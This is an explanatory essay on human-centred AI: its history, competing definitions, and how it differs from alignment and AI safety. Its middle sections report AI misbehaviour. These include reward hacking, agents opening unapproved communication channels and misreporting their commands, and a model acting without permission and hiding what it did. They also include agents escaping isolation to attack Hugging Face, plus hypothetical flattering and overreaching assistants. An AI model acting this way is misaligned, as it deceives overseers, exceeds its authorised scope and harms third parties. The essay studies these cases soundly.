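# Human-centred AI: augmenting people rather than replacing them

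## What human-centred AI means and where the idea came from

Human-centred AI is the agenda of building artificial intelligence that extends what people can do and stays under their control, instead of replacing them. Its supporters include interface designers, computer scientists, economists and policy advisers, and they apply it to things as different as digital cameras, hospital software and national research plans.

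The agenda combines three claims: AI should extend human abilities; people should be able to understand, direct, interrupt and reverse what a system does; and design should start from the needs of the people who will use the system or live with its results. A system can satisfy one of these claims without satisfying the others. Software that trades shares for a fund manager may raise her returns while acting too fast for her to interrupt it. Automatic lifts have a stop button and meet an obvious need, but they put lift operators out of work. Alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, is a separate aim, since a system can do exactly what its owner wants and still take over all of an employee's work.

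### Augmentation, automation and replacement

Automation is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine. Augmentation is any use of AI that lets a person do more or better work while she still does a meaningful part of it. Replacement is automation so extensive that the activity no longer needs her contribution. Automation describes what happens to a task, whereas augmentation and replacement describe what happens to a person, so the three terms do not form a single scale.

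Suppose a translator needs ten hours to translate the manual for a hospital pump, and spends four of them looking up the client's approved terms. A glossary tool that supplies the terms automates this task completely and improves the job as a whole. She can finish in six hours, or spend the four spare hours on the warnings and dosage tables, where a mistake could hurt a patient.

In another arrangement, a program writes a full draft for her to edit. This saves seven hours of composing but adds three hours of comparing the draft with the original line by line, so the total is again six. Whether this is augmentation depends mostly on whether the agency pays for those three added hours. If it does, she catches the sentence in which the machine dropped a "not". If it pays only for the other three, she can do little more than skim, and her approval means little. In the last arrangement, the client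 sends the manual to the program and publishes the result without hiring a translator.

If a machine takes over a share *a* of the original hours, and checking its work takes a share *c* of those hours, output per hour of human work is multiplied by 1/(1 − *a* + *c*). For both the glossary and the carefully edited draft, this is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. When checking takes more time than the machine saves (*c* greater than *a*), the person gets slower. When there is little to check, the gain grows without limit as *a* approaches 1, and at 0.9 one translator does the work of ten. At exactly 1, no human hours remain to be made more productive. If demand for translations stays the same, one translator's tenfold gain leaves nine others without work, so a system that augments one person can replace her colleagues. Anyone who claims that a system "augments people" therefore has to specify which people,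 and whether the claim concerns a task, a job or a whole occupation.

### Symbiosis and augmentation in the 1960s

The wish to use computers in this way is about as old as artificial intelligence. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. He argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right element from a set, and that many intelligence tests measure this ability. Machines already amplified physical power, and Ashby thought they could amplify the power of selection too. The idea became known as intelligence amplification.

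J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, gave it a practical form in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working time, and found that about 85 per cent of what he called thinking time went on preparing to think, by searching, calculating and plotting. To compare several experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent hours putting the results into comparable form, then needed only seconds to see the answer. Licklider proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while the computer did the routine work in between, fast enough for the two to go back and forth during a single train of thought. The computers of the day could not do this, since they ran jobs in batches and returned the output later, so he also listed what engineers would have to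 build, including machines that many users could share at once, better memory, and displays on which a person and a computer could both draw.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking, but defended symbiosis as the best arrangement for a long interim.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, was less interested in the division of labour than in a person's overall capability. In "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962) he defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as she needs to, and derive solutions. This included finding quicker and better solutions, and solving problems that had seemed insoluble. He treated a person and her language, tools, methods and training as a single system. To show how much the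 tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and had people write with it. They wrote slowly and badly, and he suggested that anyone who could only write like that would also think and plan differently. He also imagined an architect who enters a building's measurements at a large screen, sees the structure redrawn after every change, and leaves the bookkeeping to a computer "clerk". Engelbart's laboratory then built such a system, called NLS, used it daily, and demonstrated it publicly in 1968.

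Artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification can use the same algorithms but differ in what counts as success. A researcher who wants an autonomous machine measures what it can do alone, while someone following Engelbart compares what a person can do with and without the machine. A machine that performs superbly by itself may help its user little if the user cannot follow or steer it. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen refined this contrast in a 2017 essay that distinguished cognitive outsourcing from cognitive transformation. In cognitive outsourcing, the user gives the machine a question and takes back the answer, as with a pocket calculator. In cognitive transformation, the machine gives the user new ways of representing a problem, as a spreadsheet does when it shows how a budget changes with each assumption. Both can augment people, but only cognitive transformation was really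 what Engelbart had in mind.

### From human-computer interaction to a named agenda

The claim about purpose thus goes back to the 1950s and 1960s, but the claim about design has another source. Licklider had studied only himself as a user, and Engelbart expected users to train for a new way of working. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (Xu, 2025) describes how engineers before the Second World War improved performance mainly by training operators to suit their machines, and after the war began to design machines to suit their operators. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) describes how the problem returned with the personal computer in the 1980s, as engineers had designed computers mostly for experts. The response was human-centred design, in which designers study users, then build and test prototypes before settling on a product. The academic field of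 human-computer interaction grew around this practice.

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman, one of the founders of human-computer interaction, publicly debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab about control over software. Maes was promoting software agents that would act on their own initiative, based on information about their user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and command. In *Human-Centered AI*, his essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he presents the current agenda as a continuation of that argument, and blames an "autonomy-first" approach for stock-market flash crashes, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two Boeing 737 MAX disasters. These cases are good evidence that automation without adequate human control can kill, but weaker evidence for his wider view that autonomy is the wrong starting point for design, because he does not weigh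 them against the accidents that automation has prevented.

In *Defining Human-Centered AI*, Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2023) found the term in an encyclopedia article from 1999, but it became a movement about twenty years later. Stanford University founded its Institute for Human-Centered AI, in 2018 according to Xu, to augment human abilities, address society's needs and draw inspiration from human intelligence. In 2019 Xu proposed a framework that joins technology, human factors and ethics, and argued that a project will fail if it neglects any of them. Without ethics it does harm, without human factors people do not adopt it, and without technical progress it has little to offer. The definition that other researchers use most comes from Shneiderman's 2020 article, which says that systems should amplify, augment and enhance human performance while being reliable, safe and trustworthy.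 The article also presented a framework in which high automation and strong human control can go together.

These founders disagree about how humanlike AI should be and whether it should act as a collaborator. In his 2019 framework, Xu calls for technology that is more like human intelligence. Shneiderman treats imitating human abilities as a separate goal of AI research and a frequent source of bad design. He prefers "supertools", powerful instruments that a person operates, to teammates and collaborators. Xu accepts AI as a possible collaborator, provided that people lead and keep final authority. His position depends heavily on that condition, which is harder to check than to state when an office system proposes a hundred decisions an hour.

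The claims can also conflict within one person's work. Shneiderman objects to a household robot that would clear an older person's dinner table, because it would erode her agency. He suggests a small dishwasher built into the table so that she can slide the plates in herself. But some older people cannot lift a plate, and others would rather not load a dishwasher. A designer who rules out the robot before asking them puts his own view of human purpose ahead of the rule that design starts from people's needs.

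### Design, economic and political versions

Part of the confusion comes from the fact that "human" can mean a user, a worker or a citizen.

In the design version of human-centred AI, the human is a user performing a task. In a typical definition, from Desolda and colleagues (2025) and reproduced by Xu, developers involve users in designing, building and evaluating the system in order to increase users' performance and satisfaction in specified tasks. An experiment can determine whether a product meets that standard.

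The economic version concerns whether AI makes workers' skills more valuable or makes employers need fewer workers. The researcher Yvonne Rogers included this concern in her 2019 definition, which calls for systems that enhance human capacities and improve human experiences "rather than replacing them through automation". Economists who advocate pro-worker AI, meaning technology that makes workers' expertise more valuable, argue along the same lines. A well-designed control room can fail by this standard if its displays let one dispatcher do the work of thirty. Twenty-nine people would lose their jobs, even if the remaining dispatcher became more capable, better informed and more satisfied.

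The political version concerns people as citizens, including those who never use the system. The European Commission's expert group on AI wrote in 2019 that human-centric systems must rest on a commitment to the common good and to human welfare and freedom. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) reports an argument by James Landay of Stanford that such AI has to be centred on communities and society as well as on users. Some critics think the literature has barely addressed this political side. *Making sense of the 'Human' in human‑centered AI* (2025) draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who held that human existence is essentially political, and recommends that researchers build that dimension into the concept. *Problematizing "Empowerment" in HCAI* (2023) objects more fundamentally that talk of empowering people with AI assumes that somebody above them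 grants the power, and that they have already lost the choice of whether to take part.

This last criticism is about the language of three published visions, so it cannot establish how real projects treat their users. It does identify a kind of fault that the other versions can leave out. A hospital may introduce software that makes its nurses more accurate and better paid, without asking them or letting any of them decline. The result is acceptable under the design and economic versions, but under the political version the hospital was wrong to introduce the software that way.

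### What reviews of the literature found

Despite these differences, most papers on human-centred AI do not define the term. Schmager and colleagues searched a large database of scientific papers in July 2022, found 215 results, and kept 109 after reading them. About two in three of those 109 contained no definition.

Existing definitions vary in what they would exclude. In their review, Schmager and colleagues tabulate nine of the most used. By a simple count, four mention enhancing people's abilities or not replacing them (Shneiderman's, Xu's, Stanford's and Rogers's). None contains the word "control", although the reviewers conclude from the same researchers' wider writings that augmentation and control are the core of the idea. In his 2019 definition, Mark Riedl asks designers to treat an intelligent system as part of a larger system of human stakeholders. That is good advice, but a company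 could follow it fully and still automate an entire department. The reviewers acknowledge that their keyword search misses papers that pursue the same idea under another name.

In their synthesis, human-centred AI is meant to augment human capabilities while maintaining human control, and it uses human-centred design to work out what people need. The longer review by Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2025), *Understanding Human-Centred AI*, sorts the elements of the concept into values, properties and purposes. The values relate to ethics, safety and performance, and the properties are oversight, comprehension and integrity. The purposes are augmentation, automation and AI autonomy. Including the last two is defensible, since automating a part can augment the whole, as with the glossary. But a concept that admits all three purposes is not enough to determine when automation has gone too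 far.

Other reviews report the same breadth. Capel and Brereton (2023) mapped more than 250 studies and found four clusters of work: explainable AI, methods for designing and evaluating AI, human teaming with AI, and ethical AI. In Xu's summary of their map, the research ranges from algorithms that model human behaviour to projects in which users take part in the design. They arranged the research by whether human values or the technology guided the work, and by whether the researchers studied systems in design or in use. Someone who models users to predict their behaviour and someone who invites users to redesign a product may both say they work on human-centred AI, yet share almost no methods.

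*What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) draws on a larger collection of 81 definitions from academic papers, international organisations, company websites and educational videos. These yielded 78 attributes, later cut to 26, including trust, empathy and attention to human factors. Xu lists nine guiding principles, including augmentation, controllability, user experience, accountability and environmental sustainability. All of these are desirable, but almost any product has something on so long a list, so a vendor can pick the attribute that suits it and leave out whether the product makes its users unnecessary.

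### A test for the label

*Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) offers a narrower definition: interactive software that uses AI models to amplify, augment, empower or enhance human capabilities while addressing concerns such as fairness, transparency and privacy. When the project put this definition to a panel of experts, a specialist in AI ethics replied that it covered only the tool, and that the reason for building the system and the control over it should also come from its human users. Another expert said it left out society-level concerns such as democracy. The first objection is right about what "human-centred" implies, and it can be turned into a test.

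A system deserves the name if the answer to each of these questions is yes for a named group of people:

1. Do they do more or better work with the system than without it, while still doing a part of the work that affects the result?
2. Can they understand what the system is doing, redirect it, stop it and undo its effects in the time that the work actually allows?
3. Did the builders find out what these people, and others whom the system affects, needed before they fixed the design, and could the findings have changed or stopped the project?

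Each question needs different evidence. Measuring the gain requires comparing people who have the system with similar people who do not. Testing control requires a trial under working conditions, for example one with deliberate errors in the machine's output, because a stop button that nobody has time to press would still pass an inspection on paper. To answer the design question, an outsider would want the project's records, especially of a case in which users objected and the builders gave way. Satisfaction surveys cannot answer any of these questions, since people can like a tool that makes their work worse.

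For the translator, the glossary easily qualifies as human-centred if translators had a say in it. The draft qualifies if she is paid under her contract for the time to compare it with the original. Otherwise it fails on control, even though the software is the same. The label therefore applies to a system as used in a particular working arrangement, and a developer cannot guarantee it when selling the system.

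An arrangement that leaves out the translator fails the first question for her, however good the translation is. For a traveller who uses the same program to read a pharmacy label abroad, and who would never have hired a translator, the answer is yes, because she can now choose the right medicine herself. Control is harder for her. She cannot read the original, so she cannot notice a wrong dose unless the program shows where it is unsure or a pharmacist checks it.

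## How the agenda differs from alignment and AI safety

People can direct, stop and correct an AI system only if it responds to their instructions, which alignment researchers try to ensure. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the related field of AI safety as aiming to reduce the risks of developing and deploying AI systems. Human-centred AI shares much of its vocabulary with both fields, including "control" and "values", but its supporters usually ask a different question about the same system.

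Alignment and safety also differ. Khlaaf (2023) objects in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI developers confuse the two. In safety engineering, a requirement states what the system should do, while safety concerns the harm it may cause even when it meets every requirement. For example, a self-driving car has to move into the correct lane before it turns. A separate safety rule forbids it to cross the lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner too sharply. A car that met only the lane requirement could do what its passenger wanted and still cause a crash.

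### How a system becomes misaligned

Many faults start with a badly specified goal. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and a system can sometimes earn it without doing what they intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes the well-known example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to keep collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. More recently, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a flaw in the testing interface, used it to copy the original, and received a high reward.

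Developers often train conversational assistants on people's ratings of their answers, but users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding, as Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues point out in *Positive Alignment* (2026). An assistant that maximises ratings can therefore serve its users badly even when they say they are pleased with it.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. Suppose a company trains a program to approve genuine invoices, and every genuine invoice in the training data happens to come from a known supplier. The program may have learned to approve known suppliers, and nobody will notice until a known supplier sends a false invoice. Researchers would call this a failure of inner alignment, the task of getting a system to learn the specified objective rather than one that coincided with it in training. They call the task of specifying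 the right objective outer alignment. OpenAI suspects a fault of this general kind in its own agents. It had trained some agents to share work through an approved tool, and agents that lacked the tool later found unapproved ways to communicate.

Deception of overseers is harder to correct, because it damages the evidence that people would use to correct it. When people reward a system for how its work looks to them, it can earn a reward for anything that makes the work look better, including a false report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that had researched ways to alter the records of their own activity. In about 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated, some of the commands shown were not the ones the agent had run, though only on a small scale.

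### What each programme judges

The table sets the two programmes side by side, with the wider field of safety between them.

| | Alignment | Wider AI safety | Human-centred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The system pursues something that its designers or users did not intend | The system, or somebody using it, causes serious harm, even if it works as intended | People lose control, skill or their part in the work, or gain nothing from the system |
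| What researchers judge | The behaviour of the model | The model together with its safeguards and surroundings | A person working with the system, compared with a similar person without it |
| What counts as success | The system keeps to its goals and limits and reports truthfully on what it did | Serious harm is rare, and people can contain it | The person does more or better work, still contributes to it, and can redirect or stop the system |
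| Where people intervene | Training data, rewards, written rules of behaviour, tests before release | Limits on access, isolation, monitoring, shutdown procedures, regulation | Choice of tasks, interface, division of work, time for checking, a say in adoption |

The difference in what researchers evaluate has the largest practical effect. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it is better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI can establish this in simulations, without observing customers at work. Most safety benchmarks can also be run without observing users. Laukkonen and colleagues mention one that covers 510 harmful behaviours, and report that models' refusal rate for harmful requests rose from almost zero in the first large language models to more than 97 per cent. This is a considerable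 achievement, but it doesn't show whether a hospital's nurses will make better decisions with the model than without it.

A trial with nurses would have the opposite weakness. Suppose a system oversteps its instructions once in 10,000 tasks, and 200 nurses each use it for 20 tasks. The trial could measure their average gain quite well, but the fault would have only about a one in three chance of occurring during it. If the fault were serious, such as deleting patient records, a good average result would not justify installing the system.

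### Four cases in one claims office

An AI system can be aligned without augmenting people, or the reverse. For example, an insurance company might have forty people who decide claims for water damage.

An AI program can be both aligned and augmenting. Suppose an insurer installs one that reads a plumber's report and the photographs for a claim, shows the relevant policy clause beside them, and marks any missing documents. The program augments the claims handler, who still makes the decision but gets through more claims with fewer mistakes. Because it does what she and her employer want from it, it is also aligned.

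**Aligned but replacing.** The company orders a system that decides claims from start to finish. The system pays what the policies cover and refuses what they exclude, and the company dismisses all forty handlers. The system would pass a test of whether it follows its owner's intentions. Khlaaf's distinction applies here because the harm comes from the intention itself. But she is concerned with hazards such as collisions and biased text, so whether lost jobs are a safety matter depends on how broadly one defines harm.

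A system aligned with human values in general would arguably take the handlers' interests into account, but it would also have to weigh those of policyholders, who may want quicker payments and lower premiums, and shareholders, who want lower costs. Calling the system misaligned because it serves some of these people at the expense of others turns alignment into a theory of justice, which a developer cannot test for before release. The system is aligned in the narrower sense of following its owner's intentions. The same reasoning underlies the worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people across a whole society lose influence even though each system obeys its owner.

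The handlers keep their jobs and get a misaligned assistant, which has learned from their ratings to agree with them. If one handler suspects that a leak was slow, and that the policy therefore excludes it, while a colleague suspects the opposite about a similar leak, the assistant gives each of them reasons to think they are right. Both still make the decisions and like the tool, so from outside the office this looks like the first case. An auditor would have to compare their decisions with the correct ones to see the difference.

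An assistant can also go beyond its authorised scope. If asked to summarise a file, it might write to the claimant's plumber for a new report and leave this out of the summary. OpenAI found this kind of problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled in late September 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming assistant, Codex. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model went ahead without asking for permission, sometimes turned to outside tools even where this might be unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had done. These faults would directly undermine a user's control, because she cannot object to or undo a step she does not know about. The evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests and its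 decision to cancel a product launch, so the company had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that developers have to balance keeping a model within scope against avoiding "laziness", where it stops when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. The claims handler would experience the same trade-off as a demand on her time. If the assistant needs her approval for each letter, she gets worn out and approves everything, but without any approval step it acts in her name without her knowledge. Alignment training can shift the balance, but somebody who knows the work has to decide which letters matter.

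**Misaligned and replacing.** The company dismisses the handlers and rewards the new system for the number of files it closes each day. The system learns to ask claimants for documents they are unlikely to have, such as the receipt for a twenty-year-old carpet, and closes the file when they do not reply. The results are excellent by the company's own measure. The company no longer employs the experienced handlers who might have noticed the pattern within a week.

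The last case shows that the two properties affect each other in practice, even though neither implies the other. Replacement can remove the people who would have noticed misalignment, and better alignment can make replacement cheaper. If the machine in the first office takes over 70 per cent of the original hours, people still do the other 30 per cent. If checking the machine's work adds hours equal to a further 30 per cent of the original total, the company needs 24 of its forty handlers for the same number of claims. If the machine becomes so reliable that checking adds only 5 per cent, the company needs 14. Each remaining handler gets more done, but ten more people are out of work. Alignment research therefore helps both those who want to augment workers and those who want to dismiss them, and it gives neither group a reason to change plans.

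### Preventing harm and doing good

Much of human-centred AI is about preventing harm, from Shneiderman's concern with air crashes to the demand for a working stop button, and some alignment researchers want to do more than prevent harm. The common summary that AI safety prevents harm whereas human-centred AI does good therefore describes neither field well.

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call most existing work "negative alignment". They compare it to psychology before about the 1990s, when the field had learned much about mental illness but little about living well. They say developers push a model away from known failures such as bias and manipulation, which leaves it in a wide middle region where its behaviour is merely not unsafe. Positive alignment would direct the model towards human and ecological flourishing while keeping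 it safe and cooperative.

Supporters of the proposal base their case partly on the gap between what people prefer, such as flattery, and what is good for them. They also argue that lists of prohibitions cannot keep up as agents become able to do more, and contain unacknowledged value judgements. A model will refuse to help build a bomb, for example, but may help a customer run a factory farm more efficiently. The proposal is still mostly a plan. Its supporters acknowledge that benchmarks for positive outcomes are only beginning to appear, and their expectation that a model with good aims will avoid many harms by itself relies heavily on an analogy with psychotherapy.

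Laukkonen and colleagues raise the objection that their approach is paternalistic. In response, they distinguish guidance a user has consented to from goals someone else imposes on her. Their model is a good doctor or lawyer, who uses greater knowledge to advise the client but leaves the final choice to her. This is a reasonable standard, but consent protects an AI user less than it protects a patient. A patient can get a second opinion from a doctor who has not spent months shaping her views, whereas someone who discusses everything with one AI assistant may renew her consent partly because of what it has told her.

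Positive alignment also differs from augmentation. Flourishing includes health, meaning and close relationships, and a person can have all of these without doing a meaningful part of any particular job. A claims handler who leaves with a generous pension and spends more time with her children might score higher on a measure of flourishing than a colleague who stays and becomes twice as productive. A supporter of human-centred AI would still say that the system had replaced her.

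In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), Shen and colleagues review more than 400 papers from 2019 to January 2024. They criticise machine-learning and philosophical work for treating alignment as static and one-way, as though the only task were to match an AI system's objectives to those of people. They propose treating alignment as continuous and mutual, which is closer to how people use software. A claims handler may discover only after a month that she wants claims sorted by cause instead of by date, and she also has to learn where the system tends to fail.

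The idea risks reviving the old habit of training people to suit their machines. Teaching handlers to recognise the assistant's typical errors increases their control, but making them rewrite their reasons in a form the program can process may reduce it, even though both count as people adapting to AI. The word "mutual" does not specify who has to do most of the adapting.

Feng and colleagues give a practical example of how human-centred AI and alignment can overlap. They worked with OpenAI on the written rules that shape how a model responds to questions about mental health. In 19 workshops over 15 weeks in 2024, nine clinical experts sorted examples of users' questions, then drafted rules and voted on them. The experts wanted to see quickly how changing a rule would alter the model's answers, so the researchers built a shared editor in which a group can write a rule and immediately try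 it out, much as designers test a rough prototype. They evaluated the editor with 22 experts in mental health and law.

The groups produced more novel rules than they did with a simpler tool, with novelty judged against the rules published by OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the new rules specified more exactly when a model should refer a user to a human expert, or which facts it should ask for early in a conversation. Novelty is a modest standard, since a new rule can be a bad one. The experts were also clinicians and lawyers, not patients or clients. The project still used a method from human-centred design to improve an alignment tool, in this case a set of rules for the model. Finding out whether the improved rules help a distressed person make better decisions would take a different study.

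### The dispute over autonomy

Some supporters of human-centred AI think that safety researchers are trying to solve a problem the industry creates for itself. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) directs this criticism at "actually existing AI", its term for the programme of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory at the time. The paper argues that this programme is committed to matching and surpassing human abilities, to making machines independent of human input and, as a practical consequence, to centralising money and decisions.

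The argument for the third is the most original. Engineers who judge a machine by what it can do without people have a reason to put as many resources as possible into it and to involve as few people as possible. For example, Microsoft invested $1 billion, through OpenAI, in developing the language model GPT-3 with about 150 employees. Siddarth and colleagues estimate that this is about as much capital per employee as Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, had in 1975.

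They consider many AI techniques useful, but want researchers and funders to support several other traditions that help people think and cooperate. Their models are Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy. Daron Acemoglu, who has since shared a Nobel prize in economics, has not changed his mind. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that redirecting AI to complement people has been his "bugbear for almost two decades".

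Shneiderman similarly objects to "autonomy-first" design. On both views, it makes little sense to build machines that act independently and then start a research field to keep them under control.

This argument makes a stronger case about priorities than about causes. The Gosplan comparison shows that capital was concentrated, but training a large model is expensive whatever its purpose, and a company that wanted only to build the best possible assistant might have spent the same billion. Preferring augmentation also does not remove the need for alignment. The flattering assistant in the claims office still needed it, although it was designed to support its users and never acted on its own.

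Safety researchers can argue that people can control a system only if it behaves as instructed. Laukkonen and colleagues criticise narrow safety work but accept that alignment with people's intentions is a necessary foundation, and that developers who cannot achieve it are unlikely to achieve anything more ambitious. Some alignment research also starts from the aim of helping a person. In work on assistance games, for example, the system has to infer what that person wants.

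An incident in July 2026 gave both sides evidence. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents had weaker safeguards than the company's public products and ran in environments meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. They got round the isolation, exchanged messages on an improvised board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues, from Redwood Research and the evaluation organisation METR, estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. No person had told them to do so. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but took part anyway.

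The immediate cause was a form of reward hacking. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Either way, they were trying to get a passing score without doing the task properly, and some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The independent investigators had only six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse much of the material. Their figures are estimates, but the two reports agree on the main events.

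For safety researchers, the incident shows that a formal right of control does little good when a system can get round the barriers that enforce it. It also exposes a gap in human-centred design. Hugging Face was not using these agents, so neither a better interface nor any agreement between OpenAI and its users would have protected it. Similarly, somebody else's agents could attack a hospital that uses AI only as a carefully supervised tool.

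Critics of autonomy can point out that the agents worked for days with nobody approving their steps. They can also cite a later OpenAI experiment in which models were more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and standing instructions of the public version of ChatGPT. The software and instructions around a model can evidently matter as much as its training, which supports the human-centred practice of judging a system in the setting where people use it. But the experiment did not put a person in charge of each step, so it is not evidence that closer human supervision would have had the same effect.

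The two positions are compatible on the main point, since a company can have good reasons to build fewer autonomous systems and still need every system it builds to follow instructions. They conflict over funding and the direction of AI development. After cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. A safety researcher can welcome that decision, but someone who agrees with Siddarth and colleagues would object that the company had changed its timetable while pursuing the same goal.

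Human control also failed at OpenAI, for the ordinary reason that the people with the power to stop the agents did not understand what the agents were doing. In late May, one team had noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and restarted the tests after repairs. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because agents can do a lot of damage in half an hour, it wants shutdown in severe cases to eventually be fully automatic. People would then decide in advance when a system has to stop, and another machine would stop it.

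## Combining high automation with human control

OpenAI's plan for automatic shutdown would take one decision away from people so that they keep control of the rest. That sounds contradictory to anyone who thinks of automation as a single scale. Many engineers have thought of it that way since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a list of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers her every option at level 2, a few at level 3 and only one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if she approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless she objects within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for her. At level 7 it always reports what it did, at level 8 it reports only if she asks, at level 9 it reports only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores her.

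On this scale, more automation always means less control. The Society of Automotive Engineers applied the same logic to its six levels of self-driving. In 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues refined the scale by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A flood-warning service, for example, can leave the first two stages to computers while officials decide whether to evacuate a town.

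### Two dimensions instead of one

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that the single scale made designers think they had to give up control to get automation. He admits repeating this idea in his own textbook. His framework treats automation and control as separate dimensions, which gives four combinations of high and low. The table shows a device for each combination, along with his four designs for relieving a hospital patient's pain.

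| Human control | Automation | Everyday device | Pain relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Mousetrap | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular times |
| Low | High | Airbag | A machine chooses the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| High | Low | Piano | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, within fixed limits |
| High | High | Phone camera | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine works out a suitable dose and explains the limits |

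Shneiderman recommends combining high human control with high automation for complex tasks that engineers do not fully understand and that people carry out in varying conditions. He does not recommend this combination for every device. Someone who wants to master the piano has to play it themselves, so a piano that played itself would not help them. An airbag has to inflate before the driver can decide anything, so he accepts low human control there, and asks for very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use.

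A phone camera combines high automation with human control. The software sets the aperture and focus, compensates for a shaking hand and adjusts for difficult light. The user decides what to photograph, from where and when, and can choose a portrait or panorama mode. She can turn the flash on or off, or leave it to the camera.

A digital camera's screen previews the picture and updates it as the photographer moves or zooms. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the friend behind it, she can override it by touching the friend's face. Afterwards she can correct the brightness, crop the picture, or delete it and take another. She doesn't need to know any optics, because she can see whether the picture is what she wanted. Shneiderman's general design principles likewise call for showing people the things they are acting on, letting them act in small reversible steps, and confirming what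 the system has done.

Nobody can take back a dose from the pain pump once it is in the patient's blood, so the designer has to prevent mistakes. In the simpler trigger design, the pump gives no further doses for six to ten minutes after each one, and limits the total over one to four hours. The more automated version adjusts the dose to the patient and her illness, and staff in a control centre watch hundreds of pumps for faults. The patient still decides when to ask for relief, which makes sense because body sensors do not measure the pain she feels.

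A patient cannot override the pump's dose limit, however much pain she is in. The limit is sensible, since an overdose could kill her, but it takes control from her and gives it to the manufacturer and the hospital. Shneiderman's diagram has one axis for all human control, so it cannot represent a conflict between the patient, the nurse and the company that built the pump.

### Tools or teammates

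In his 2022 book, Shneiderman turned the framework into advice about what to build. HFES's *Book Review* (2022), from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, sets out his four pairs of alternatives and notes that they overlap considerably. The first option in each pair is a common ambition in AI research, and the second is what he would build instead:

- **Intelligent agents or supertools.** An intelligent agent is software that thinks like a person, while a supertool extends what its user can do. The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022) gives the example of a music recommender that listeners adjust with sliders.
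- **Teammates or tele-bots.** A tele-bot is a machine that a person operates, often from a distance, such as a surgical robot. It has sensors and precision that no human colleague could offer.
- **Assured autonomy or control centres.** Instead of relying on guarantees that a system will behave well alone, people in a control centre see what it is doing and what it will do next. They can step in, and they have a record to investigate afterwards.
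- **Social robots or active appliances.** A cash machine serves customers well without looking or talking like a bank clerk.

The main argument for calling AI a tool concerns responsibility. If a surgical robot cuts in the wrong place, an investigator can question the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer, but describing the robot as a teammate makes it easier to blame the software. The choice of word may also affect design, because engineers who try to imitate a human colleague may neglect what computers do better than people, such as searching huge databases.

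Xu argues that AI can be more than a tool. Earlier machines, such as washing machines, follow fixed rules and run only when someone starts them, but an AI system may act first, adapt to new circumstances and infer what its user wants. The person and the AI then each have to keep track of what the other knows and is doing. Xu concedes that current AI is not yet an effective collaborator and that the idea of teaming could lead designers to give up human control, so he sets the condition that people lead.

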